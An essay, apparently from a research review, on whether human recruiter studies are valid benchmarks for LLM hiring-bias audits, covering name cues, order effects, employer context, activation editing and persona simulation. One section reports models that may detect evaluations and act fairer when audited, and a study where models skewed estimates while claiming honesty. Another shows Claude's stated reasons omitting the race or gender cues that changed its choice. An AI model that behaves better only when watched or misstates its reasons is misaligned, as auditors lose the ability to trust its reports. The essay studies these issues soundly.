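However, researchers can't correct every survey result by adding seven points. The German figure applies to one country, one minority and one kind of job, and the education results show that a survey can also overstate a penalty.

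Correspondence experiments such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's are the better benchmark for claims about how recruiters actually hire. They have their own weaknesses, including the choice of names, and Pickett is right that when they disagree with a survey, the survey isn't necessarily wrong. Where possible, researchers should report how a model compares with both experiments and surveys. The German study would suit this well, because a researcher could give a model its field applications and survey vignettes, then compare each set of decisions with those of the employers who received the same material.

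### When survey answers are the right benchmark

Social scientists originally developed vignettes to study attitudes and judgments about what is right, and Forster and Neugebauer recommend that researchers continue to use them for this. Some questions about language models also concern such judgments. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a model treats a gap in employment the way the hospital's recruiters think it should be treated. The recruiters' answers to vignettes would be a better guide to this than their decisions about real applicants, which may reflect haste or prejudices they would not defend.

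A survey is also the only practical benchmark for impressions of applicants, such as those Van Borm and Baert collected. Researchers could ask a model the same questions.

Socially desirable answers are less of a problem here. An employer who invites Turkish applicants in a survey only because it seems proper still shows what employers consider proper. That answer can't be taken as the employer's private opinion, but a company may reasonably want its model to follow the standard its recruiters endorse, especially when the law requires it. The researcher can then report that the model agrees with recruiters' stated judgments, but not that it treats applicants as recruiters do.

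## Whether the same vignette asks a model the same question

A model and a recruiter given the same vignette may answer different questions. They may infer different things from the applicant's name, or use a scale differently, as the students and GPT-4 did when they rated certifications. Small changes to a vignette can also shift a model's answers by more than the gap the researcher wants to measure.

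### What else a name conveys

Keita and colleagues point out that a name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race and gender. It can also suggest age, because names go in and out of fashion. Bertrand and Mullainathan used names from birth certificates of the 1970s, which suited applicants in their twenties in 2001. Gao and colleagues took some of their names from the same list in 2026, when people born in those years were around fifty, and gave them to applicants for entry-level jobs. They kept the applicant's age the same within each pair, which should limit the problem.

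Extra signals like these don't distort a comparison if they affect people and models in the same way. But a model, unlike a person, processes a name as tokens, and rare names usually take more tokens than common ones. Keita and colleagues cite earlier research in which the number of tokens changed models' answers. Distinctively Black names are also rarer in text than typical white ones, so a racial gap may partly reflect how often each name appeared in the model's training data. Recruiters may also react to unfamiliar names, but not necessarily to the same ones. A researcher can test whether name rarity or token count contributes to the gap by adding rare white names and matching the groups on frequency and number of tokens.

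Adding pronouns to make an applicant's gender clearer can introduce another signal. Rozado asked models to choose between two CVs, only one of which had pronouns after the name. The models chose the one with pronouns 53 percent of the time, and the pronouns helped both men and women. An audit can avoid this imbalance by adding pronouns to every CV, but its applications then differ slightly from those in a human study that used names alone.

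The cue may also be more noticeable to one reader than to the other. Suppose a share $r$ of readers notice it, and the rest treat the two applicants alike. If the gap among those who notice is $d$, the measured gap is

$$r \times d.$$

If the cue registers with 60 percent of recruiters and in 100 percent of a model's answers, and its effect when it registers is $d = 5$ points for both, the measured gap is 3 points for the recruiters and 5 for the model. The model looks more biased even though the perceived group has the same effect on its answers as on the recruiters' answers.

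Removing the name from a vignette doesn't make it neutral for a model, because models can detect faint cues to a candidate's background. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 de-identified résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. The résumés differed only in a section on community activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. The nine open-weight models tested always identified the background when the section made it explicit. With the faintest cues, they identified it between 9 and 69 percent of the time, depending on the model. Chen and Xiao did not test people, so it is unclear whether a recruiter would notice as much.

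### Separating the name from the wording

In Keita and colleagues' study of 2,484 résumés, the men's versions received higher average salary estimates than the women's in all ten combinations of five models and two personas. The gaps ranged from $756 to $2,715, or about 1 to 3 percent. Most recent models in Gao and colleagues' audit, however, slightly favoured women when deciding whom to call back. Both results may be right, since the Bocconi researchers also found that women received lower salary suggestions than men but the same average scores.

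However, the men's and women's versions differed in more than the name, honorific and pronouns. Some of the men's leadership phrases, such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair", sound more senior than "team lead" or "people manager", which appeared only in the women's versions. An employer could reasonably offer a board committee chair more money. Even when both versions contained "business leader", their other descriptive words differed. In those pairs, the men's estimates were still higher in all ten combinations, but the difference was statistically clear in only six.

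The experiment with 300 résumés, in which Keita and colleagues combined each name line with each set of descriptive words, gives a sharper test. Let $S_{MW}$ be the average salary for a man's name line with the women's wording, and define the other three combinations in the same way. The full gap then splits exactly into two parts:

$$S_{MM}-S_{WW}=\tfrac12\big[(S_{MM}-S_{WM})+(S_{MW}-S_{WW})\big]+\tfrac12\big[(S_{MM}-S_{MW})+(S_{WM}-S_{WW})\big].$$

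The first part changes the name line while keeping the wording fixed, and the second does the reverse. The table gives each part as a percentage of the average estimate for the original women's versions.

| Model | Man's name line, ordinary recruiter | Men's wording, ordinary recruiter | Man's name line, senior expert | Men's wording, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (n.s.) | +1.03 | −0.19 (n.s.) | +1.49 |
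| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.47 | +1.03 | +0.45 (n.s.) | +1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.33 | +2.34 | +1.99 | +1.68 |
| Mistral 7B | +1.19 | +2.48 | +0.47 (n.s.) | +2.85 |

The men's wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, but the man's name line clearly did so in only four. For GPT-4o-mini, the wording accounts for the whole gap, so a study that changed everything at once would have reported that this model favours men, while one that changed only the name line would have found no clear difference.

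Even the name line combines several signals. About 40 percent of the women's versions used "Mrs.", which shows that the applicant is married, while "Mr." doesn't show marital status. Using "Mrs." instead of "Ms." significantly changed the gender gap only in GPT-3.5, by around $500.

The instruction also affected the size of the gap. Keita and colleagues sometimes asked for a salary "based on the name only", although the model still received the whole résumé. In eight of the ten combinations, this produced a larger gap than asking the model to use the entire profile. They warn that such an instruction may invite the model to rely on the name, so the gap under that instruction shows how a model can respond to a name rather than how it usually would.

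The study appeared in November 2026, but all five models it tested date from 2023 or 2024. OpenAI had already retired GPT-3.5, so the experiment with 300 résumés could include only the other four. The salary gaps may not apply to current models, but tests of those models still need to separate the effect of names from the effect of wording.

### Choosing between CVs or rating them alone

Rozado gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions. One CV in each pair had a man's name and the other had a woman's, and each model saw every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman in 56.9 percent of nearly 31,000 decisions, and every model favoured women to a statistically significant degree. When the models rated each CV alone from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations, and no individual model showed a significant difference.

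If the models had simply chosen the CV they would have rated higher, a difference that small would have led them to choose the woman about 53 percent of the time, assuming ratings follow a bell curve. The direct comparison therefore seems to have strengthened the preference. Rozado argues that comparing people side by side brings out biases that remain hidden in separate ratings. Alternatively, many CVs may have tied on the ten-point scale, so that a preference too slight to change a rating could still decide the choice.

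The order of the CVs mattered more than the names. The models chose the first CV 63.5 percent of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured the first position. Because Rozado swapped the names, men and women benefited equally from coming first, so the order can't explain the preference for women.

But even when the order is balanced, a strong order effect can make a gender preference look smaller. A model that always chose the first CV would select equal numbers of men and women, and would appear unbiased. As a rough estimate, suppose 27 percent of the choices (63.5 minus 36.5) went to the first CV regardless of the names. Women must then have won about 59 percent of the remaining choices to reach 56.9 percent overall.

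The models had to make some of these choices only because they could not declare a tie. Chen and Xiao tested this by pairing each résumé that had the activities section with the same résumé without it. When forced to choose, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. The forced choices also produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 relative to the Anglo versions, far below the four-fifths threshold for adverse impact. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94 percent of pairs, and the apparent disparity disappeared.

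Chen and Xiao conclude that the forced choice created the disparity. That conclusion is reasonable if an employer can invite both candidates. But if only one interview place is left, someone has to break the tie, and a slight preference could decide who gets it. It is better to use the recruiters' format when comparing a model with recruiters, and a hiring system's own format when predicting its decisions.

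The kind of decision also matters. In a follow-up from the Manhattan Institute, twenty models chose between two people for outcomes such as a promotion or a layoff. They chose women for 56.4 percent of the favourable outcomes, but men for only 51.3 percent of the unfavourable ones. The order effect was also weak or absent for unfavourable outcomes. A simple preference for women should have protected them from layoffs about as much as it helped them get promotions, although the two sets of scenarios used different documents.

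In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) varied the persona in the prompt and also found that its effect depended on the task. The persona made little difference to a model's scores on a test of general knowledge. Bias was clearer when the model graded a user's answers, and pronounced when it gave advice on salary negotiations. We therefore can't assume that a result from one task holds for another, even with the same model.

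### Adding details about the employer

An employer who receives an application knows the company and how many people it can interview, while a model has only the information in the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether supplying such details changes the result.

In one study, researchers varied the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from information technology and asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to several paragraphs about fairness. In the simple version of the test, gaps between groups were close to zero, so the instructions appeared to work.

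Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, but left the instructions against bias unchanged. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash invited Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones when the details were about Meta. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants and women.

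It was hard to predict which details would matter. When the three commercial models gave brief reasons before answering, the gap produced by Meta's details disappeared. It came back when the prompt also said that only about the top 10 percent of applicants should get an interview. Removing Meta's statements about valuing people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities, left gaps of similar size. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps.

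Part of the change may come from the models becoming more selective. Mistral Small accepted 87 percent of applicants in the simple version and 40 percent in the realistic one, and percentage-point gaps can be larger at the lower rate. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, the 2-point gap in the simple version corresponds to a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations, which would produce a gap of around 4 points when 40 percent are accepted. The observed gap was 11 points, so selectivity alone probably does not explain it.

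The evidence is limited to models from 2024 and 2025, résumés from a single field, and prompts that usually lacked a detailed job description. Gaebler and colleagues and An and colleagues both found similar gaps after varying the details in their prompts, so context doesn't always change the result. Still, a model that passes a bare vignette test may fail a fuller one, so a human benchmark from real vacancies is a poor match for a prompt with little detail about the employer.

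Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. In one case, it accepted a Black woman, saying her government experience was transferable, but rejected a white man with the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automatic search for such unmentioned influences, which also found some in a hiring task. A model's explanations are therefore weak evidence that it judged an applicant on the same grounds as a recruiter would.

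### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks propose to remove the influence of race and gender inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. They compared the average activations for prompts about different groups to find the direction in which they differed. For each attribute, they then edited the activations while the model was reading an application:

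$$v' = v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u.$$

Here $v$ is the original list of activations, $u$ is a unit vector in the direction that separates the two groups, and $b$ is the midpoint between the groups along that direction. The product $v\cdot u$ is the application's position along that direction. After the edit, every application lies at the midpoint, so the model can no longer use this direction to distinguish the groups.

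The remedy usually reduced the gaps in four open-weight models to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. The directions came from a separate set of artificial prompts, but they also worked on the real résumés. They even reduced the racial gap when the only cue to race was an alumni group at a historically Black or mostly white college. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

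In the realistic version, the edit had the unwelcome effect of raising Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But closing a 12-point gap by raising one group's rate would increase the overall rate by only 6 points if the groups are the same size, so the edit must have affected something else as well. An employer also needs access to the model's internal calculations to use this method, which rules out commercial models available only through a company's interface.

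### Whether the model recognises the test

A person who guesses that a survey is about discrimination may give the answer that seems proper. A model might do something similar, but from different clues. A survey respondent who judges several applicants may notice that the names keep changing. A model that receives each application in a separate request can't compare the names, but it may have learned about the original experiments from its training text. Gao and colleagues used names from lists in two well-known studies, so a name like Lakisha may suggest a famous experiment as well as a demographic group.

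*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can often detect when researchers are evaluating them. This is difficult to measure because the ranking of models can depend on which model generated the examples of ordinary use that serve as a comparison. A prompt that elicits this ability well from one model can also do little better than chance on another.

If a model is more careful when it recognises an audit, it will look fairer in the audit than it is in use. A model's claim to be impartial can't rule this out. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause, and many claimed, in at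 least some of their reasoning, to be giving an honest and accurate figure. These results show hidden bias, not an effect of recognising a test.

The evidence from hiring studies is indirect. GPT-3.5 refused to evaluate Lippens's two candidates on their ethnic background, which shows that a side-by-side comparison can make the purpose of the test obvious. However, this evidence comes from one old model that Lippens questioned directly.

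Another possible explanation for Karvonen and Marks' results is that the models recognised the simple version as a test but took the realistic one for a real task. However, both versions contained the same instructions, most of which named race and gender, so neither did much to hide its purpose. The realistic version also changed how selective the models were and gave them much more to read. Karvonen and Marks note that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is impartial or only acting that way for the evaluator, but they did not test whether the models recognised the audit.

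They looked for signs of hidden bias inside the models. Models with more internal activity related to race and gender in the simple test seemed to show larger gaps in the realistic one. They consider this exploratory because they tested few models and could have done the analysis in many ways. Even a firm result would show only that the models had encoded race and gender, not that they had recognised a test.

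Recognition of the test is therefore a possible reason for small gaps in simple audits, but none of the hiring audits described here establishes it. Researchers could check by telling the model, at random, either that an application is real or that it is part of an evaluation, and then comparing the gaps. They could also ask the model what the task is for in a separate request, so that the question does not influence the hiring decision.

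### Checks for each problem

| Problem | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A name signals more than the group | Use many names, matched on frequency and perceived class, and repeat the test with another kind of cue | The gap changes with the cue |
| Descriptive words change along with the name | Combine each name with each set of words | The gap follows the words |
| The prompt favours a particular answer | Write several prompts that ask for the same decision | The gap depends on the prompt |
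| The model favours the first CV | Show every pair in both orders, and allow ties in a separate run | The choice changes when the order does |
| The vignette leaves out what an employer would know | Add a full advertisement, details of the company and the number of interview places | A gap appears, disappears or reverses |
| The model recognises the test | Use names from outside the published lists, and vary whether the prompt mentions an evaluation | The gap shrinks when the model has reason to suspect a test |

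The Manhattan Institute recommends that employers average several decisions made with the candidates in random order. An audit should also report how often reversing the order changes the choice, because the average doesn't show this.

Three kinds of cue, four prompts, two orders and two levels of detail make 48 versions of each comparison, which is too many for recruiters to judge but not for a model. The researcher can choose one version in advance for both the recruiters and the model, then give the other 47 to the model alone. The shared version allows a comparison with people, and the others show how much the model's result depends on how the researcher asks. If the model has a smaller gap than the recruiters on the shared version but a much larger one when the prompt describes the company, the researcher can call it less biased than the recruiters only on the shorter vignette.

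## Whether one model can be compared with many recruiters

A human benchmark averages the decisions of many people who differ from one another, while a model's result usually comes from one system answering many times. Researchers report a standard error for both, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance, but the two standard errors reflect different sources of chance variation. The same average gap can also affect applicants differently when one model makes all the decisions.

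### What a standard error covers

In a study of people, each recruiter has a personal gap between groups. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of these gaps across recruiters, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the results of single pairs within one recruiter's decisions. If $R$ recruiters judge $k$ pairs each, the standard error of the average gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Rk}}.$$

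The first term shrinks only when the researcher adds recruiters. It accounts for the different average that another group of recruiters would have given, so the result can apply to other recruiters like those in the study.

In an audit of one model, $R$ is 1, so $\tau$ cannot be estimated. The reported standard error is only $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, which covers the choice of résumés and any randomness in the answers, but not what another model would have done. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns psychologists against the same mistake of counting repeated answers from a model as if they came from separate participants.

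Gao and colleagues' audit measures GPT-3.5's racial gap more precisely than the average gap across models in general. GPT-3.5's gap is 2.1 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points because the model judged 24,024 pairs. Treating the fourteen models as a sample of models in general gives an average gap of 0.6 points in favour of Black names, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Even this wider margin is probably too narrow, since the fourteen models were not a random sample and several came from the same developers.

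An employer who uses only one model may not care about models in general. Comparing that model with the average recruiter is legitimate if the claim is limited to the version and prompt tested. But the average can be a poor guide for a particular employer. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, the companies' racial gaps averaged 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.9. If those gaps follow a bell curve, a model with a one-point gap against Black applicants would be less biased against them than the average company but more biased than about 28 percent of companies. Those companies would discriminate more against Black applicants if they switched to the model.

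### When many employers use the same model

Suppose employers contact 25 percent of white applicants and 23 percent of equally qualified Black applicants, and everyone applies to the same 50 employers. If the employers decide independently, each Black applicant can expect an average of 11.5 replies instead of 12.5. Now suppose all 50 use one model that has the same gap and always makes the same decision about the same résumé. For 98 of every 100 Black applicants, the name makes no difference. The other two lose all 50 replies. The average loss is one reply per person in both cases, but the shared model concentrates the loss on a few people who can't recover by applying elsewhere.

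Real vacancies, prompts and cutoffs differ, so actual results should fall between these extremes. Bommasani and colleagues found that applicants assessed by a single vendor were rejected everywhere more often than they would be if the decisions were independent. The employers in Kline and colleagues' data showed no such pattern.

Using different models may not make the ratings independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and compared a quarter of the ratings with their own. When one model rated an applicant higher than the researchers did, the others tended to do so too. These differences from the researchers' ratings, which the paper treats as errors, had a correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies, and the correlation was higher for more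 accurate models. Some of this correlation is an artefact, because a mistake in the researchers' rating would appear as an error in every model.

They then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms decided independently, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a model chosen at random from the set, the figure was around 20 percent. If all the firms used the same model, it would be 75 percent, because every firm would pick the same people.

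Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that this worry is exaggerated. If the first firm hires the top candidate, the next firm with the same ranking hires the runner-up. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, a shared algorithm changes who ends up without a job, but not how many people do. They also point out that discrimination is easier to detect and correct in one algorithm than in many.

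This doesn't contradict the simulation, which counted interviews, because several firms can interview the same person but only one can hire them. The argument also does little to reduce the concern about small gaps. If a model slightly favours one group, it marks down the same applicants each time, even if total employment stays the same.

### The Ecuador experiment

Abril and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with 277 recruiters in Ecuador, whom they had hired for what looked like ordinary consulting work. On a website that imitated recruitment software, each recruiter chose between two candidates for each of ten vacancies, ranging from janitorial assistant to software developer. Each vacancy had ten possible pairs, which made 100 choices, and between 17 and 40 recruiters made each one. The candidates in a pair had similar education, experience and age. In most pairs they differed in gender,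 sexual orientation or whether they came from Venezuela.

The researchers then created four artificial teams of 277 members. Each member faced the same ten choices as one of the recruiters. Three teams consisted of GPT-4o-mini with different prompts and no memory between choices. The fourth team chose at random.

To put everyone on one scale, Abril and colleagues treated the ten choices as an exam. The "correct" answer was whichever candidate most of the plain model team had chosen. They scored the exam with item response theory, a method from educational testing that allows for some questions being harder than others. The probability that recruiter $i$ matches the model's answer to question $j$ is

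$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j(\mu_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is recruiter $i$'s score, which is higher for recruiters who choose more like the model. $\beta_j$ is the score at which a recruiter has an even chance of matching the model on question $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is how sharply that question separates high scorers from low ones. The researchers set the mean of the recruiters' scores to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

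The last column of the table roughly converts these scores into matches out of ten, ignoring differences between the questions. Someone who chooses at random ten times will match the model five times on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The random team's scores had a standard deviation of 0.98, so one unit on the scale equals about 1.6 matches.

| Team | What each member had | Average score | Standard deviation | Approximate matches out of ten |
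|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | The task and both profiles | 1.77 | 0.76 | 8.3 |
| Model with traits | Also one recruiter's background, personality and test scores | 1.53 | 0.72 | 7.9 |
| Model with traits and limited information | The same traits, but only the parts of the profiles that this recruiter had opened | 0.80 | 0.99 | 6.8 |
| Recruiters | The website | 0 | 1.00 | 5.5 |
| Random choice | Nothing | −0.30 | 0.98 | 5.0 |

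The recruiters were closer to random choice than to any model team. When Abril and colleagues tried to reproduce the recruiters' scores by mixing the random team with the plain model team, the best fit was 89 percent random and 11 percent model.

### Why recruiters looked almost random

Abril and colleagues conclude that people are less systematic than the model. That may be true, but the experiment can't show that any individual recruiter was inconsistent, because nobody judged the same pair twice. A recruiter who always favoured experience and another who always favoured education would both be consistent, yet each might match the model only about half the time.

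Ten choices are also too few to reveal lasting differences between recruiters. The members of the random team had no preferences, but their scores varied as much as the recruiters' did, so chance alone could have produced the recruiters' spread. Abril and colleagues found that recruiters' traits explained only 9 percent of the variation in scores. With 16 traits and 277 people, traits unrelated to the scores would still explain about 6 percent. Noise is a simpler explanation for the low figure than the one Abril and colleagues infer, which is that the scores capture a new dimension of behaviour.

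The candidates were also closely matched by design, so sensible recruiters could easily disagree. Castleman and colleagues showed that such choices are hard for models too. GPT-4o-mini's consistent choices in Ecuador may therefore reflect a slight preference rather than good judgment. That preference could even be for a position on the page, since most models in Rozado's audit favoured the first CV. A position preference would look like consistency if each pair always appeared in the same order.

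The matching was not perfect, however. Recruiters were less likely to agree with the model on jobs that required a degree and on pairs whose ages differed by more than a year, so the level of agreement depends partly on which jobs and candidates the researchers picked.

The scale itself is the most serious limitation. The plain team was scored against its own majority choices, so it was bound to score well. With about 28 members making each choice, even a team that chose at random would match its own majority about 58 percent of the time. The plain model matched roughly 83 percent of the time, so most of its consistency seems real. But the scale measures only agreement with the model and treats every kind of disagreement alike. If the model's choices had nothing to do with nationality, a recruiter who rejected every Venezuelan would score about the same as someone tossing a coin.

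Abril and colleagues treat random choice between equal candidates as a standard of fairness, and suggest that many recruiters come closer to it than some of the model teams do. Other results from the same experiment show that the recruiters were not neutral. *The Migrant Penalty in Latin America* (Zanoni and Fabregas, 2024) analysed the choices between an Ecuadorian and a Venezuelan, using a larger sample of 391 recruiters. The recruiters chose the Ecuadorian 59 percent of the time and proposed salaries 2 to 3 percent lower for the Venezuelan. They showed no systematic preference when neither candidate was a migrant and the two did not differ in any other group characteristic.

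The Venezuelan profiles also mentioned education or work in Venezuela, so the penalty may partly reflect foreign qualifications. The penalty was 26 percentage points in jobs that required local knowledge or contact with the public, and 10 points in other jobs. The recruiters' personality, experience and cognitive scores did not predict the penalty.

The penalty doesn't seem to have come from a small group of hostile recruiters either. Between 20 and 30 percent of recruiters chose the Ecuadorian every time, and about 24 percent would have done so if every recruiter had the same 59 percent chance of making that choice. But each recruiter made at most three such choices, so the study could have missed substantial differences between them.

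To find out whether GPT-4o-mini was less biased than these recruiters, the researchers would need to compare how often each team chose the Venezuelan, the woman or the gay candidate. They can't determine this from a score for resemblance to the model.

### What happens when models replace respondents

The lack of variation is also a problem for researchers who use models as substitutes for human participants. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 published experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. In each one, the original participants had read about an invented situation and said how they would respond.

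Depending on the model, 73 to 81 percent of the main effects replicated, but only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions did. This matters for any audit that tests whether a gap between groups depends on the sector, because a model that gets the main effects right may still get the interaction wrong.

The models' standardised effects were also two to three times as large as the human ones. The models produced a significant effect in 68 to 83 percent of cases where the original study had found none. Some of those studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, but that is unlikely to explain such a high rate.

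In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Li Ning suggests that the models' answers simply vary less, because a researcher who calls a model many times is still calling essentially the same model. Less variation makes a standardised effect such as Cohen's d larger. Suppose recruiters and a model both rate one group 0.3 points lower. If the recruiters' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the model's have one of 0.6, the standardised gaps are

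$$\frac{0.3}{1.5}=0.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.3}{0.6}=0.5.$$

The model then looks two and a half times as biased, although it penalises applicants by the same amount. A comparison with recruiters should therefore report the gap in rating points or percentage points. For the same reason, researchers can't use a model's answers to decide how many people a human study needs. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes a case where doing so gave a far too optimistic answer.

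The models reproduced human results much less often when the subject was race, gender or ethics. According to researchers at Tsinghua University, the models tended to give ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms. A model that fails to reproduce human discrimination may be treating applicants better, so this isn't necessarily a fault in a bias audit. But these models were least reliable as stand-ins for people on the subjects that matter most in research on hiring discrimination.

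*AI as Respondent*, by Peng, Aassve and Cavalli of Bocconi University, compared models with people on two large factorial surveys, with 5,186 respondents in China and 5,906 in the United States. The surveys were about family ideals, so the results are only indirect evidence about recruitment. The researchers gave the original vignettes to GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek, which they tested in English and Chinese, and added personas based on real respondents.

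The models mostly matched people's answers in the direction and order of the effects. Both gave higher ratings to families with better communication, more respect in the community and higher incomes. But the models put more weight on harmony and respect than people did, and they did not reproduce the differences between men's and women's answers.

The variance of the models' ratings was between 1.1 and 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people. This lower variance would make the same difference in ratings look 7 to 54 percent larger on a standardised scale. If the models' answers in Cui and colleagues' experiments were less varied than people's by a similar amount, that would explain only part of the two- to threefold increase. The models may also have reacted more strongly than people to whatever the experimenters changed.

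### What personas recover and what they miss

Researchers usually address this lack of variation with personas, telling the model to answer as a thousand different people instead of asking it the same question a thousand times. In a pilot study, Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, gave models personas with demographic and psychological traits, and the variance of the answers rose by a factor of 2.4. They then compared the models' results with those of a large project that had repeated well-known psychology experiments on people. Personas raised the share of studies in which the models agreed with the human results from 7.7 percent to 37.5 percent, but the models still disagreed with the human results in most studies.

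Variation added by personas is useful only if it resembles the variation among real recruiters. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) tested two open-weight models on more than 70,000 answers by Americans to the World Values Survey. Adding personas did not clearly improve accuracy overall and often reduced it. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions, but it fell sharply on a few questions and for some underrepresented groups. A researcher who used personas to study how minority recruiters make decisions could therefore get worse data than without personas.

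Imitating particular people is harder still. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study of "digital twins", models that imitate specific individuals. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, and their correlation with the individual's own answers was only about 0.2. Earlier research cited in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that personas work best where people already agree, but here they would need to reproduce disagreement between recruiters.

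The Ecuador results fit this pattern. The gap between plain GPT-4o-mini and the average recruiter was 1.77 standard deviations. Telling the model about a recruiter's background, personality and test scores reduced the gap by only 0.24. Also limiting it to the information that the recruiter had opened reduced the gap by another 0.73, so what recruiters read apparently mattered about three times as much as their background, personality and test scores.

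Even this may overstate how well the imitation worked. A model with less information will probably choose less predictably, which moves it away from the plain model and towards the recruiters' average. That could happen even if it agreed with the recruiter it was imitating no more often than before. A better test is whether each imitation agreed with that recruiter more often than with others who saw the same pair.

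*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research that found models describe how a group's answers are distributed better than they simulate the group's members. It may therefore be more reliable to ask a model directly about the range of opinion among recruiters. But its answer would be an estimate of how recruiters behave, and a benchmark has to come from recruiters themselves.

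A researcher can measure the spread between recruiters with only ten or so vignettes per recruiter, if several hundred recruiters take part. The researcher calculates how much the recruiters' personal gaps vary and subtracts the variation that chance would produce, as Kline and colleagues did for companies. The researcher can then compare the model's gap with the whole range of recruiters' gaps as well as with their average.
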